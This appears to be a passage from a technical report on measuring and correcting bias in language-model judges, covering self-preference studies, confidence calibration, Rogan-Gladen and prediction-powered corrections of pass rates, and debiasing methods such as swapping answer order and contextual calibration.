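When Qwen2.5-72B compared its own answers with Llama-3.1-70B's, it gave its own 52.3% of the wins. The panel gave them 54.5%, so Qwen's DBG score was −2.2 points, and if anything it slightly underrated its own answers. Llama gave Qwen's answers only 50.0%, so comparing the two judges without the panel would suggest self-preference. The panel is imperfect and agreed with people on only 74 of 100 test pairs. Its errors largely cancelled out, however, since it gave the stronger model in that test 66% of the wins and people gave it 63%.

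Small models had by far the highest DBG scores on general instructions. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger judges are less biased. But a judge that guesses at random also gets a high score if its own answers are poor. It gives itself half the wins, so if it deserves only 8%, it scores 42 points without favoring its own answers.

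Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) did not need a panel for *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* because they used tasks with checkable answers: maths problems, multiple-choice questions and short programs. They had each of 11 judges compare its own answers with those of seven other models, showing each pair in both orders, and looked at the pairs where exactly one answer was right.

On the maths problems, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in such a pair, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. Yet when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because its own answer was rarely the wrong one. Suppose its answer is right in 96 of 100 such pairs, and it chooses its own answer in all 96. If it also chooses its own answer in 86% of the other four pairs, about 97% of its choices of its own answer are still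 correct.

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that stronger models generally chose their own wrong answers more often than weaker models did, especially on maths and multiple-choice questions. This relationship with model size is the opposite of the one found in the DBG study, at least where self-preference does harm.

A judge might also choose its own wrong answer because the question is hard and it can't tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this with a swap:

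1. Find a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than an opponent's.
2. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer.
3. Replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that is also worse than the opponent's, and record the probability that the judge votes for that one.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

If authorship makes no difference, the result should be about zero. They applied the swap to 37,448 pairs from four earlier studies, including both of those above. On average, it explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

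Their results for Qwen2.5 on general instructions help to explain the disagreement about size:

| Judge's parameters | Votes for own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 points |

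The smallest model was guessing, which can explain its high DBG score. The larger models voted for worse answers less often, but the rate rose more when the worse answer was their own. Larger judges can therefore be both more accurate and more self-preferring.

The swap has weaknesses. Two wrong answers may not be equally wrong, although restricting the test to identical wrong answers gave similar results. For tasks without checkable answers, other language models supplied the labels. Some maths results depend on as few as 20 questions. If a replacement answer comes from the judge's model family, the subtraction also removes any preference for that family.

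The studies also disagree about whether it helps to have judges reason in writing before the verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges who did so chose their own wrong answers less often. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit after the swap, and Qwen models seemed to favour themselves more. Reasoning may just make a judge better at rejecting wrong answers, whoever wrote them.

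The difference in the last column matters most when you rank models. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.3-70B gave 65% of its vote to its own wrong answers and 42% to other models' wrong answers. The 42% share reflects a serious weakness in the judge, but that weakness helps every model that answers wrongly, so only the extra 23 points give Llama an unfair advantage.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested whether judges favor their own work when writing style can't affect the scores. Ten recent models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then scored all the sets from 1 to 7. Kimi K2.6 scored its own sets 1.09 points higher than the other sets, but most of the other judges also rated Kimi's sets highly. The researchers found no average self-preference after controlling for quality and each judge's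 strictness. This analysis excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores for every criterion. Because the models wrote no text, the test can't detect a preference for a model's own writing style.

They did find that the judges scored a set about 0.4 points higher when told it was "your own selection" than when told it was another language model's, regardless of who had actually chosen it. Developers should therefore hide the author's name in all of these tests.

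### Confidence within each group

The last test compares the judge's average confidence with its accuracy in each of the groups above. It shows where the judge's confidence is least reliable, but it can't replace the other tests. The judge in the length example is right on 77% of the pairs where it picks the longer answer and 80% of those where it picks the shorter one. If it always reports 78% confidence, it looks well calibrated in both groups. Only splitting the pairs by human preference shows that it is right 90% of the time when the longer answer is better and 60% of the time when the shorter one is.

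The 14 judges that Tian and colleagues tested on JudgeBench show how far confidence and accuracy can diverge. The way of measuring confidence made a large difference to ECE:

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, ten votes | ECE, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77–85% | 12% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 18% | 35% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26% | 35% | 34% |
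| GPT-4o | 50–51% | 39% | 47% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42–43% | 47% | 54% | 54% |

For nine of the 14 judges, estimating confidence by asking ten times and counting votes gave a higher ECE than using the judge's stated confidence. GPT-4.1 was right 63% of the time, and its ECE of 35% implies that about 98% of its votes agreed. A judge can make the same mistake ten times, so consistent verdicts are only weak evidence of correctness.

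Combining judges helped, but the result depended on which model combined their verdicts. A simple majority vote was right on 80% of the pairs. When Tian and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B the other judges' verdicts and explanations and asked it to decide, it was right on 86%, with an ECE of 6%. GPT-4o in the same role was right on only 50%, with an ECE of 44%.

GPT-4.1 was still more accurate when its confidence was high. It was right on 83% of the verdicts where its stated confidence was in the top or bottom tenth of the scale, compared with 63% overall. These verdicts made up 38% of the total, and presumably almost all were in the top tenth. If a developer accepted them without review, about one in six would be wrong.

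## Correcting the average score a biased judge reports

Platt scaling gives inaccurate estimates for a new model whose pass rate differs from that of the calibration set. A developer who knows the judge's true positive and true negative rates can instead use them to estimate the share of valid outputs from the share the judge accepts. This corrects the average score but not individual verdicts.

### From the reported pass rate to the true one

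Write $g$ for the true pass rate and $P$ for the share of outputs the judge accepts. The judge accepts a share TPR of the valid outputs and a share 1 − TNR of the invalid ones, so

$$P = g \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-g)(1-\text{TNR})$$

Collecting the terms in $g$ gives $P = (1 - \text{TNR}) + J g$, where $J = \text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1$. Solving for $g$ gives the correction:

$$g = \frac{P + \text{TNR} - 1}{J}$$

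Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

For the lenient judge, with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, the first equation becomes $P = 0.75 + 0.21g$:

| True pass rate | Judge reports | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85.5% | +35.5 points |
| 70% | 89.7% | +19.7 points |
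| 92.5% | 94.4% | +1.9 points |
| 100% | 96.0% | −4.0 points |

The formula recovers the first column from the second. For example, (0.897 − 0.75) / 0.21 = 0.70. Without the correction, two models that differ by 22.5 points appear to differ by less than five.

Lee and colleagues derive that the error changes sign at a true pass rate of $(1-\text{TNR})/(2-\text{TPR}-\text{TNR})$, which is 94.9% for this judge. Above that rate, so few outputs are invalid that the judge wrongly rejects more outputs than it wrongly accepts, and the pass rate it reports is too low even though it is lenient.

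The same formula corrects a judge that is too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested checking programs that 19 language models had written to grade the work of AI agents. For all 19 models, the programs had a lower TPR (21% to 70%) than TNR (79% to 96%). A checker with a TPR of 60% and a TNR of 90% would report a true average score of 70% as 45%, and the formula gives (0.45 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.50, which is 70%.

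The correction requires a judge that accepts valid outputs more often than invalid ones, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. If $J$ is zero, the judge accepts the same share of outputs from every model, so that share gives no information about the true pass rate.

### How a low J magnifies errors

Dividing by $J$ magnifies any error in $P$, by a factor of 4.8 when $J = 0.21$. If the lenient judge grades 1,000 outputs and accepts 89.7%, sampling error alone gives that figure a 95% margin of error of 1.9 points, which the correction widens to 9.0 points. A person who labelled just 100 of the outputs would estimate the pass rate equally well, so about ten of this judge's verdicts provide as much information as one human label. For the balanced judge, with both rates at 90% and $J = 0.80$, the corrected margin would be 3.7 points.

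These margins assume that the developer knows TPR and TNR exactly. If either rate is slightly wrong, or $P$ is off by chance, the formula can return impossible values. For example, if the lenient judge happens to accept 97% of a sample, the corrected pass rate would be 105%. Code usually cuts such results off at 0% or 100%, which hides how uncertain they are.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) shows how easily this happens with few labels. It used a judge to check whether items that language models recommended were in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, the TNR estimate used three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a different failure, with a judge that monitored AI agents handling customer transactions. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, so the formula couldn't give a defect rate above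 zero, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

### Confidence intervals

Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in TPR and TNR. For $n$ graded outputs and a calibration set with $m_1$ valid and $m_0$ invalid outputs, the standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{n} + \frac{(1-g)^2\,\text{TNR}(1-\text{TNR})}{m_0} + \frac{g^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}$$

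The three terms come from the outputs the judge graded, the invalid calibration examples and the valid ones. The section on testing a judge used 960 random labels, of which 72 were invalid. With those labels, 1,000 graded outputs and a true pass rate of 70%, the margin grows from 9 points to 17. Grading a million outputs would reduce it only to 15, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the labels.

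The approximation is unreliable for small samples, so Lee and colleagues first add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind TPR and TNR, and about two of each to the count behind $P$. They also shift the centre of the interval slightly. In the example, the interval runs from 53% to 87%.

In simulations with a TPR of 90%, a TNR of 70% and 200 calibration labels, these intervals contained the true pass rate close to the intended 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw $P$ almost never contained it, except near the point where the two kinds of error cancel. Lee and colleagues then tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They estimated the win rates of six models with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, using 100 random splits that each set aside 10% of the human votes for calibration. The intervals contained the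 true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits, but they extended 9 to 13 percentage points on either side of the estimate.

How a developer divides the labels between valid and invalid outputs also affects the width. The formula gives the narrowest interval when

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = \frac{1-g}{g}\sqrt{\frac{\text{TNR}(1-\text{TNR})}{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}}$$

For the lenient judge and a model with a 70% pass rate, nearly half of the labelled examples should be invalid. With 960 labels split this way, the margin would be 12 points instead of 17, although finding that many invalid outputs takes extra work. Lee and colleagues use a simpler rule, $m_0/m_1 \approx (1/P - 1)\sqrt{(1-\text{TNR})/(1-\text{TPR})}$, which assumes that the TNR and TPR are both close to 100%. For this judge, the simpler rule gives an invalid share of only a third, so the full formula is better when the TNR is low.

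### When the correction isn't worth making

The corrected figure can be further from the truth than the raw one, a problem epidemiologists have known about since at least 2003. When the true pass rate is 92.5%, the lenient judge's raw figure is only about two points too high, while the corrected figure, with 1,000 verdicts and the same 960 labels, has a standard error of almost five points. The correction helps when the true pass rate is 70%, because the raw figure is then wrong by 20 points.

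The 960 human labels might also be more useful on the new model's own outputs, where they would give its pass rate to within three points without any judge. Lee and colleagues work out when a calibrated judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels on the model itself, assuming that the judge grades an unlimited number of outputs. If TPR and TNR are equal, both must exceed about 85%, and the true pass rate must not be too close to 0% or 100%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons with human preferences. For weaker judges, the correction saves labels only if the developer reuses one calibration set for many models.

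### Fourteen judges and six annotated models

Jain and colleagues tested this kind of reuse in their study of feedback on student programs. The 14 models used as judges had also written the feedback, and people annotated the feedback from six of them. The true pass rates ranged from 86.5% for GPT-4 to 95.4% for Claude Opus 3, and the others were all close to 93%.

The largest single error in these pass rates was an underestimate of 17.6 points, although the judges' agreeableness bias would be expected to produce overestimates. One judge gave Qwen Coder Plus a pass rate of 75.2% when the true rate was 92.8%.

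Majority voting, which counted feedback as valid if at least eight of the 14 judges accepted it, initially had errors of up to 14.8 points. Judges had garbled the required format in 9.7% of the verdicts, leaving them missing, and each missing verdict had the same effect as a vote against the feedback. Jain and colleagues recovered many of these verdicts by standardising labels, matching misquoted feedback to the original and repairing line numbers. This cut the missing share to 3.5% and the largest error to 4.8 points.

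The majority still caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. A minority veto, which rejects feedback if at least four judges reject it, caught 30.9% and accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Its largest error after the repairs was 2.8 points. No voting rule could have caught all the invalid feedback, because each of the 14 judges missed more than a quarter of it. Judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic graders used in training, cites a finding that nine leading judges provide only about as much independent information as two votes.

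How well the veto corrects the average score also depends on the true pass rate. By the equation for $P$, its false rejections and false acceptances cancel out at a true pass rate of about 94%, which is close to the rates of five of the six annotated models. The same veto would report a true pass rate of 70% as 88%. Developers also need human labels to find out that four is the right number of votes.

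The most accurate method was a regression that estimates everything at once. It treats the pass rate $g_i$ of each model and the TPR and TNR of each judge as unknowns, 42 in total, and fits them to the 196 acceptance rates $P_{ij}$ of 14 judges on 14 models. Its first loss compares these with the rates $\hat P_{ij}$ that the equation predicts:

$$L_{\text{pred}} = -\frac{1}{196}\sum_{i,j}\left[P_{ij}\log \hat P_{ij} + (1-P_{ij})\log(1-\hat P_{ij})\right]$$

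This loss can't determine the pass rates by itself. If a judge accepts 89.7% of one model's outputs and 94.4% of another's, true rates of 70% and 92.5% with a lenient judge fit exactly, but so do true rates of 89.7% and 94.4% with a perfect judge. Adding judges doesn't help, because changes to each judge's TPR and TNR can offset a rescaling of all the pass rates. A second loss therefore ties the estimates to the human labels:

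$$L_{\text{cal}} = 2\,\text{RMSE}(g) + \text{RMSE}(\text{TPR}) + 10\,\text{RMSE}(\text{TNR})$$

RMSE is the root mean squared difference between the estimates and the values measured on the annotated models. The TNR has a large weight because much depends on estimating it accurately. Jain and colleagues chose the weights by trying many combinations. Because they had only six annotated models, they probably evaluated those combinations on the same models they used to measure the error.

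| Method | Human labels needed | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single judge | None | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote, original data | None | 14.8 points |
| Majority vote, repaired data | None | 4.8 points |
| Minority veto, repaired data | Enough to choose the threshold | 2.8 points |
| Regression | None | 15.8 points |
| Regression | Five annotated models | 1.2 points |

With one annotated model, the regression roughly matched the veto, and with more it did better. Missing verdicts hardly affected it. However, the table's errors for the regression (1.2 points) and the veto (2.8 points) are not quite comparable. Calibrating on five of the six models leaves only one for testing, so the regression's figure is an average of six single errors, while the veto's is the largest of six. In a separate comparison on held-out models, the veto's largest error was 4.4 points, and the regression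 beat the veto with every possible choice of four or five annotated models. The regression's advantage therefore looks real, though smaller than the table suggests. These results all come from one task, and other domains remain to be tested.

### When TPR and TNR differ between models

Both the formula and the regression assume that a judge has the same TPR and TNR on a new model as on the models used for calibration. Suppose the lenient judge's TNR rises from 25% to 35% on a new model because that model's mistakes are easier to spot. If 70% of the outputs are valid, the judge accepts 86.7% of them all. A developer who still uses a TNR of 25% gets (0.867 − 0.75) / 0.21, or 55.7%, which is about 14 points too low even though the judge has become more accurate.

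Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives this error for large samples. With $\Delta$ for the rate on the new model minus the rate used in the formula,

$$\text{error} = \frac{g\,\Delta\text{TPR} - (1-g)\,\Delta\text{TNR}}{J}$$

where $J$ comes from the calibration set. At a pass rate of 92.5%, the ten-point rise in TNR would cause an error of only 3.6 points, because few outputs are invalid. But a fall in TPR from 96% to 94% would cause an error of 8.8 points. For a judge with a low $J$, small changes in the TPR can matter more than large changes in the TNR when most outputs are valid.

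The rates do change in practice. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve about 4,400 problems in maths, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and judge one another's solutions. Judges were much worse at catching the errors of stronger models. On maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution, so the gap isn't just due to stronger models failing on harder problems. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which judges noticed, whereas strong models made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

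The TPR rose only slightly with the model's strength but depended on the problem's difficulty. Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so on hard problems they sometimes rejected a correct solution because their own was wrong. Zhou and colleagues attributed 39% of the false rejections on hard problems to such mistakes. A calibration set of easy questions would therefore overstate the TPR on hard ones.

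Developers usually have labels for older models and want to evaluate a newer one, so the fall in TNR tends to make the new model look better than it is. If a judge's TPR stays at 90% but its TNR falls from 68% to 17%, it will accept 88.6% of the outputs of a new model whose true pass rate is 80%. Applying the formula with the old TNR gives 98%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected score.

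There are signs of unstable rates in the studies that rely on them. The veto's overall TPR and TNR imply that it should have overestimated GPT-4's pass rate by more than five points, yet its largest error on any model was 2.8, so its rates on GPT-4's feedback were probably different (missing verdicts might explain part of this). Lee and colleagues also checked whether their correction recovers the true ranking of the six Chatbot Arena models:

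| Judge | Share of votes used for calibration | Raw ranking fully right | Corrected ranking fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

If TPR and TNR were the same for every model, $P$ would rise with $g$, and the correction could not change a ranking. It did, so the calibration must have used separate rates for each model, and Gemini's consistently wrong raw ranking suggests that those rates actually differed. With GPT-4.1, whose raw ranking was mostly right, correcting with few labels did more harm than good.

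### Using labels from the new model

Labelling some of the new model's own outputs removes the need to assume stable rates, and it also allows other corrections. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the labelled outputs, finds how far the judge's acceptance rate on them exceeds their true pass rate, and subtracts this excess from the acceptance rate on everything else. A refinement, PPI++, uses

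$$\hat g = \bar Y + \lambda\,(P_{\text{new}} - P_{\text{labelled}})$$

where $\bar Y$ is the share of labelled outputs that people consider valid, and the two values of $P$ are the judge's acceptance rates on the unlabelled and labelled outputs. With $\lambda = 1$ this is plain PPI, and with $\lambda = 0$ it ignores the judge. PPI++ picks the $\lambda$ that gives the smallest variance, so it relies on a good judge more than on a bad one.

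Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen formula in large samples when the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same source. Their variance formulas show how much this matters for the judges in this report. Here are the 95% margins for a model with a 70% pass rate, 100 labelled outputs and 1,000 further verdicts:

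| Method | Lenient judge (96%, 25%) | Balanced judge (90%, 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 9.0 points | 9.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 28 points | 8.2 points |
| PPI | 9.3 points | 6.8 points |
| PPI++ | 8.6 points | 6.1 points |

With the lenient judge, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a far worse estimate than the 100 human labels alone, and even PPI++ barely improves on them. Every method helps when the judge is balanced.

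Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula because PPI fails when the labels come from a model with a different pass rate. For example, the lenient judge overstates an old model's true pass rate of 92.5% by 1.9 points. Subtracting 1.9 points from the 89.7% it reports for the new model gives 87.8%, but the true rate is 70%. In their simulations, only the Rogan–Gladen formula stays unbiased when the pass rate changes but TPR and TNR do not. Fiedler shows that when PPI++ uses labels from another model, its estimate is unbiased only if $\lambda = 1/J$, which turns it into the Rogan–Gladen formula, with the same sensitivity to a low $J$.

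### Corrections that point the wrong way

Fiedler's main concern is comparing two models when only one has labels. He used questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam benchmark, so he knew which answers were right. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged the reasoning of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the final answer removed. Qwen represented an existing model with labels, and Gemma 3 represented a new model without them. He used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

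The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The estimates in the PPI++ column use labels for both models but the same total number of labels as the shared correction.

| Subject and judge | True | Raw | Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | Rogan–Gladen, labels for each model | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
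| Maths, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the correction with shared labels put it 33 or 22 points behind, with intervals that excluded any advantage. Gemma 3 was already behind in the raw scores. When two models share TPR and TNR, the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by $J$, so the correction can enlarge the difference but never reverse its sign. Here it enlarged the difference from 12.7 points to 33 because $J$ on Qwen's answers was 0.38.

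The raw scores were wrong because Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's right answers and only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Fiedler's error formula predicts that this difference would lower Gemma 3's corrected accuracy by about 46 points, most of the actual 52-point error.

Part of the mismatch may come from the design of the test. The judges had to decide whether the reasoning was sound and sufficient, but an answer counted as right if its final letter was right. Both judges had a TPR of 74.6% on Gemma 3's biology answers, which could mean that some of its right answers came with too little reasoning. A real evaluation can have the same flaw if the human labels and the judge's prompt use different criteria.

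Giving each model its own rates removed the confident wrong answer but made the intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ gave the right sign in biology and an estimate close to zero in maths. It overestimated Gemma 3's lead in biology, and with Mistral Large its interval just missed the true value. All the biology estimates used the same random split of the questions, so an unlucky calibration set may partly explain these errors.

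### What to check and report

Fiedler recommends two checks before trusting a corrected comparison. The first is $J$ for each model, with a confidence interval. When Mistral Large judged Gemma 3's biology answers, $J$ was 0.09 and the interval included zero, so the judge might have been unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. The second is $\Delta J$, the difference in $J$ between the two models. In biology it was about −0.3 with both judges, and the intervals excluded zero, which is clear evidence against sharing labels between the models.

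In maths, the intervals for $\Delta J$ included zero, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a confident lead even though the models were practically equal. Passing both checks is therefore not enough to justify sharing a correction, especially when two models are close. Two models can also have the same $J$ with different TPRs and TNRs, so it helps to compare those rates directly. Both checks need labels for the new model, which removes much of the benefit of reusing old ones.

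His reporting advice amounts to this:

- State whether a score is raw or corrected, and by which method.
- State how many labels the calibration used, which models they came from and whether the compared models shared them.
- Give TPR, TNR and $J$ for each model with confidence intervals, and $\Delta J$ for comparisons.
- Give a confidence interval for the result and say which sources of uncertainty it covers. For two models tested on the same questions, resample whole questions so that their answers stay paired.
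- If $J$ is low or $\Delta J$ is large, make a weaker claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result.

These failures don't refute the earlier studies, but people may apply the studies' methods where their assumptions don't hold. Lee and colleagues claim only that the formula still works when the pass rate changes, and they warn that TPR and TNR may shift with the length, style or type of the outputs. They suggest estimating the rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting the score within each group and combining the results. This would help when the mix of groups changes, but not when a new model makes subtler mistakes within every group.

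Jain and colleagues tested the assumption of stable rates under favorable conditions. Their annotated models had similar pass rates, mostly near 93%, where a change in TNR causes little error, and their regression averaged over 14 judges and up to five annotated models. Fiedler used one labelled model, pass rates were near 75%, and the TPR differed by 24 points. A developer whose new model resembles several annotated ones is closer to Jain and colleagues' situation.

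When that is unclear, one can recompute the result over a plausible range of rates. If the lenient judge accepts 89.7% of a new model's outputs and its TNR is between 15% and 35%, the true pass rate could be anywhere from 43% to 80%. With a range that wide, labelling 100 of the new model's outputs is a better use of time than refining the correction.

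## Correcting individual verdicts

Correcting the pass rate doesn't change individual verdicts. A developer who needs to know which of two answers is better, or which outputs to block, has to correct the verdicts too. A verdict changes only if its logit crosses zero. Dividing the logit by a positive temperature can't change its sign, but adding or subtracting an amount can. The corrections below differ mainly in how they find that amount.

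### Judging both orders

For position bias, the developer can show the judge each pair in both orders and average the logits. Suppose a judge leans towards the first answer by 1 logit, and without that lean its logit for answer A over answer B would be −0.5:

| Order | Logit for A | Probability of A | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 | 62% | A |
| B first | −0.5 − 1 = −1.5 | 18% | B |
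| Average | −0.5 | 38% | B |

The lean cancels, so nobody has to measure it or label anything. The lean can vary from pair to pair, as long as it's the same in both orders of a given pair. Averaging the two probabilities gives 40% instead of 38%, but in this model it always leads to the same verdict. If the judge gives only a verdict and no probability, the result here is a tie. *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators* (2024) has the judge score both answers in each order, adds up each answer's scores, and picks a winner at random if the totals are equal.

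In this model, the order of the answers decides the verdict only when they are close in quality. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that pattern on 80 questions. When GPT-4 compared two chatbots of similar quality, Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT, swapping the order changed 46% of its verdicts. When it compared Vicuna with the weaker Alpaca-13B, the swap changed 5%. With ChatGPT as the judge, the swap changed 82.5% of verdicts in the first comparison and 52.5% in the second, and ChatGPT favoured the second answer. The prompt told both judges not to let the order affect them.

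Wang and colleagues then had the judges write out their reasoning before scoring, averaged several runs, and compared the results with the majority view of three annotators. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 52.7% to 60.9% with six runs in one order, and to 62.5% with three runs in each order. For ChatGPT the figures were 44.4%, 55.6% and 58.7%. Most of the gain came from the reasoning and the averaging, while swapping the order added between one and three correct verdicts out of 80.

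Disagreement between the runs also helps to decide which verdicts people should check. When the annotators' majority view replaced the 20% of GPT-4's verdicts on which the runs disagreed most, accuracy rose by 11.3 points. This rise implies that about 56% of the replaced verdicts had been wrong, compared with 37.5% of all verdicts. The final accuracy of 73.8% is uninformative, because the replacements were right by definition.

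A judge can also be biased towards a letter, like the content moderators that changed their verdicts when "A" and "B" swapped meanings. The usual swap changes both an answer's position and its letter, so both biases cancel. Swapping only the positions leaves the letter bias in. *CalibraEval* (2024) considers all four combinations of position and letter. It learns a mapping from raw to corrected probabilities that makes the judge's corrected probability for an answer as similar as possible across the four, again without human labels.

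Another label-free approach is to warn the judge about a specific bias, or to have it examine its first verdict for bias and then reconsider. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) proposes both for recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6. The warning in the 2023 prompts failed, which is a reason to test this approach before relying on it. For position bias, the paper measures whether the verdict stays the same when the answers are swapped, but a judge can pass that test while choosing the worse answer both times.

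Swapping does nothing about length bias, because the longer answer is still longer in second place.

### Subtracting the lean on an empty input

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, estimated a model's bias toward one answer by giving it an input with no content. GPT-3 classified film reviews as positive or negative after seeing two examples. When the review was just "N/A", GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%, where an unbiased model should give 50%.

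Zhao and colleagues' correction, contextual calibration, divides each class's probability by the probability that class received for the empty input, and picks the class with the larger result. A review with a 58% probability of being positive gets 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 for "positive" and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10 for "negative", so the verdict becomes negative. In log-odds, the method subtracts ln(0.618 / 0.382), or 0.48, from every input. This is equivalent to Platt scaling with a multiplier of 1 and an intercept set without labels. Zhao and colleagues compare the method to zeroing a weighing scale, and distinguish it from making confidence match accuracy.

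A model's bias toward one answer depends on the prompt, so a developer has to measure it again whenever the prompt changes. When the prompt contained three positive examples followed by one negative, the smallest GPT-3 model tested classified nearly 90% of reviews as negative, although half were positive. The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points across a range of tasks. These models are now old, and current judges may have much less of this bias.

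The method assumes that an unbiased model would give every answer equal probability when the input is empty, which isn't always true. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a model that classifies whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", the model tends to predict yes, probably because the two texts match, and the correction then adds a bias.

The problem is worse for a judge that accepts or rejects single outputs. A good judge should reject an empty answer. If it gives that answer a 5% chance of being valid, contextual calibration treats this as a bias towards rejection and adds 2.94 to the logit of every output. The judge then accepts any output it had given more than a 5% chance. For a judge that compares two answers, 50% is the right response to two identical empty ones. Even for this judge, swapping the order of the answers seems better than contextual calibration,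 since it removes the bias on the actual pair instead of estimating it from an artificial one.

### Reweighting favoured scores

A judge that grades on a scale may overuse certain numbers. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* measures this by asking the judge for random numbers on the same scale. An unbiased generator would choose each number equally often. The method changes the logit $l(y)$ of each score $y$ to

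$$l(y) + \lambda\left[\log U(y) - \log P_{\text{random}}(y)\right]$$

where $U$ is the even distribution and $P_{\text{random}}$ is the judge's own. On a scale with five scores, a number that the judge picks half the time loses $0.92\lambda$, and one that it picks 5% of the time gains $1.39\lambda$. The strength $\lambda$ comes from between 208 and 1,500 examples with human scores, so the method does need some labels. One version puts the grading instructions before the request for a random number, in case the favoured numbers depend on the task.

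The paper compares this with contextual calibration and with the reweighting that Sato and colleagues tested, which uses how often people give each score. The table shows the average rank correlation with human scores for five open judges with 7 to 14 billion parameters:

| Task | No correction | Contextual calibration | Human score frequencies | Random numbers, with task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.130 | 0.156 | 0.127 | 0.138 |
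| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.368 | 0.322 | 0.380 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.619 | 0.681 | 0.610 | 0.715 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.563 | 0.628 | 0.558 | 0.617 |

By this measure, the random-number method and contextual calibration each did best on two tasks, a weaker result than the paper's claim to outperform earlier methods suggests. Reweighting by human frequencies slightly worsened results on all four. The averages also depend heavily on one judge. On sentence similarity, the random-number method raised Llama's correlation from 0.07 to 0.47, while the average for the other four judges rose only from 0.75 to 0.78. Reweighting seems worth trying on a judge that heavily overuses a few numbers, but much less so on other judges.

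With more human ratings, a developer can directly learn the map from the judge's scores to people's scores. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* describes the straight-line map mentioned earlier and a neural network that learns a curved one, for judges whose bias changes along the scale.

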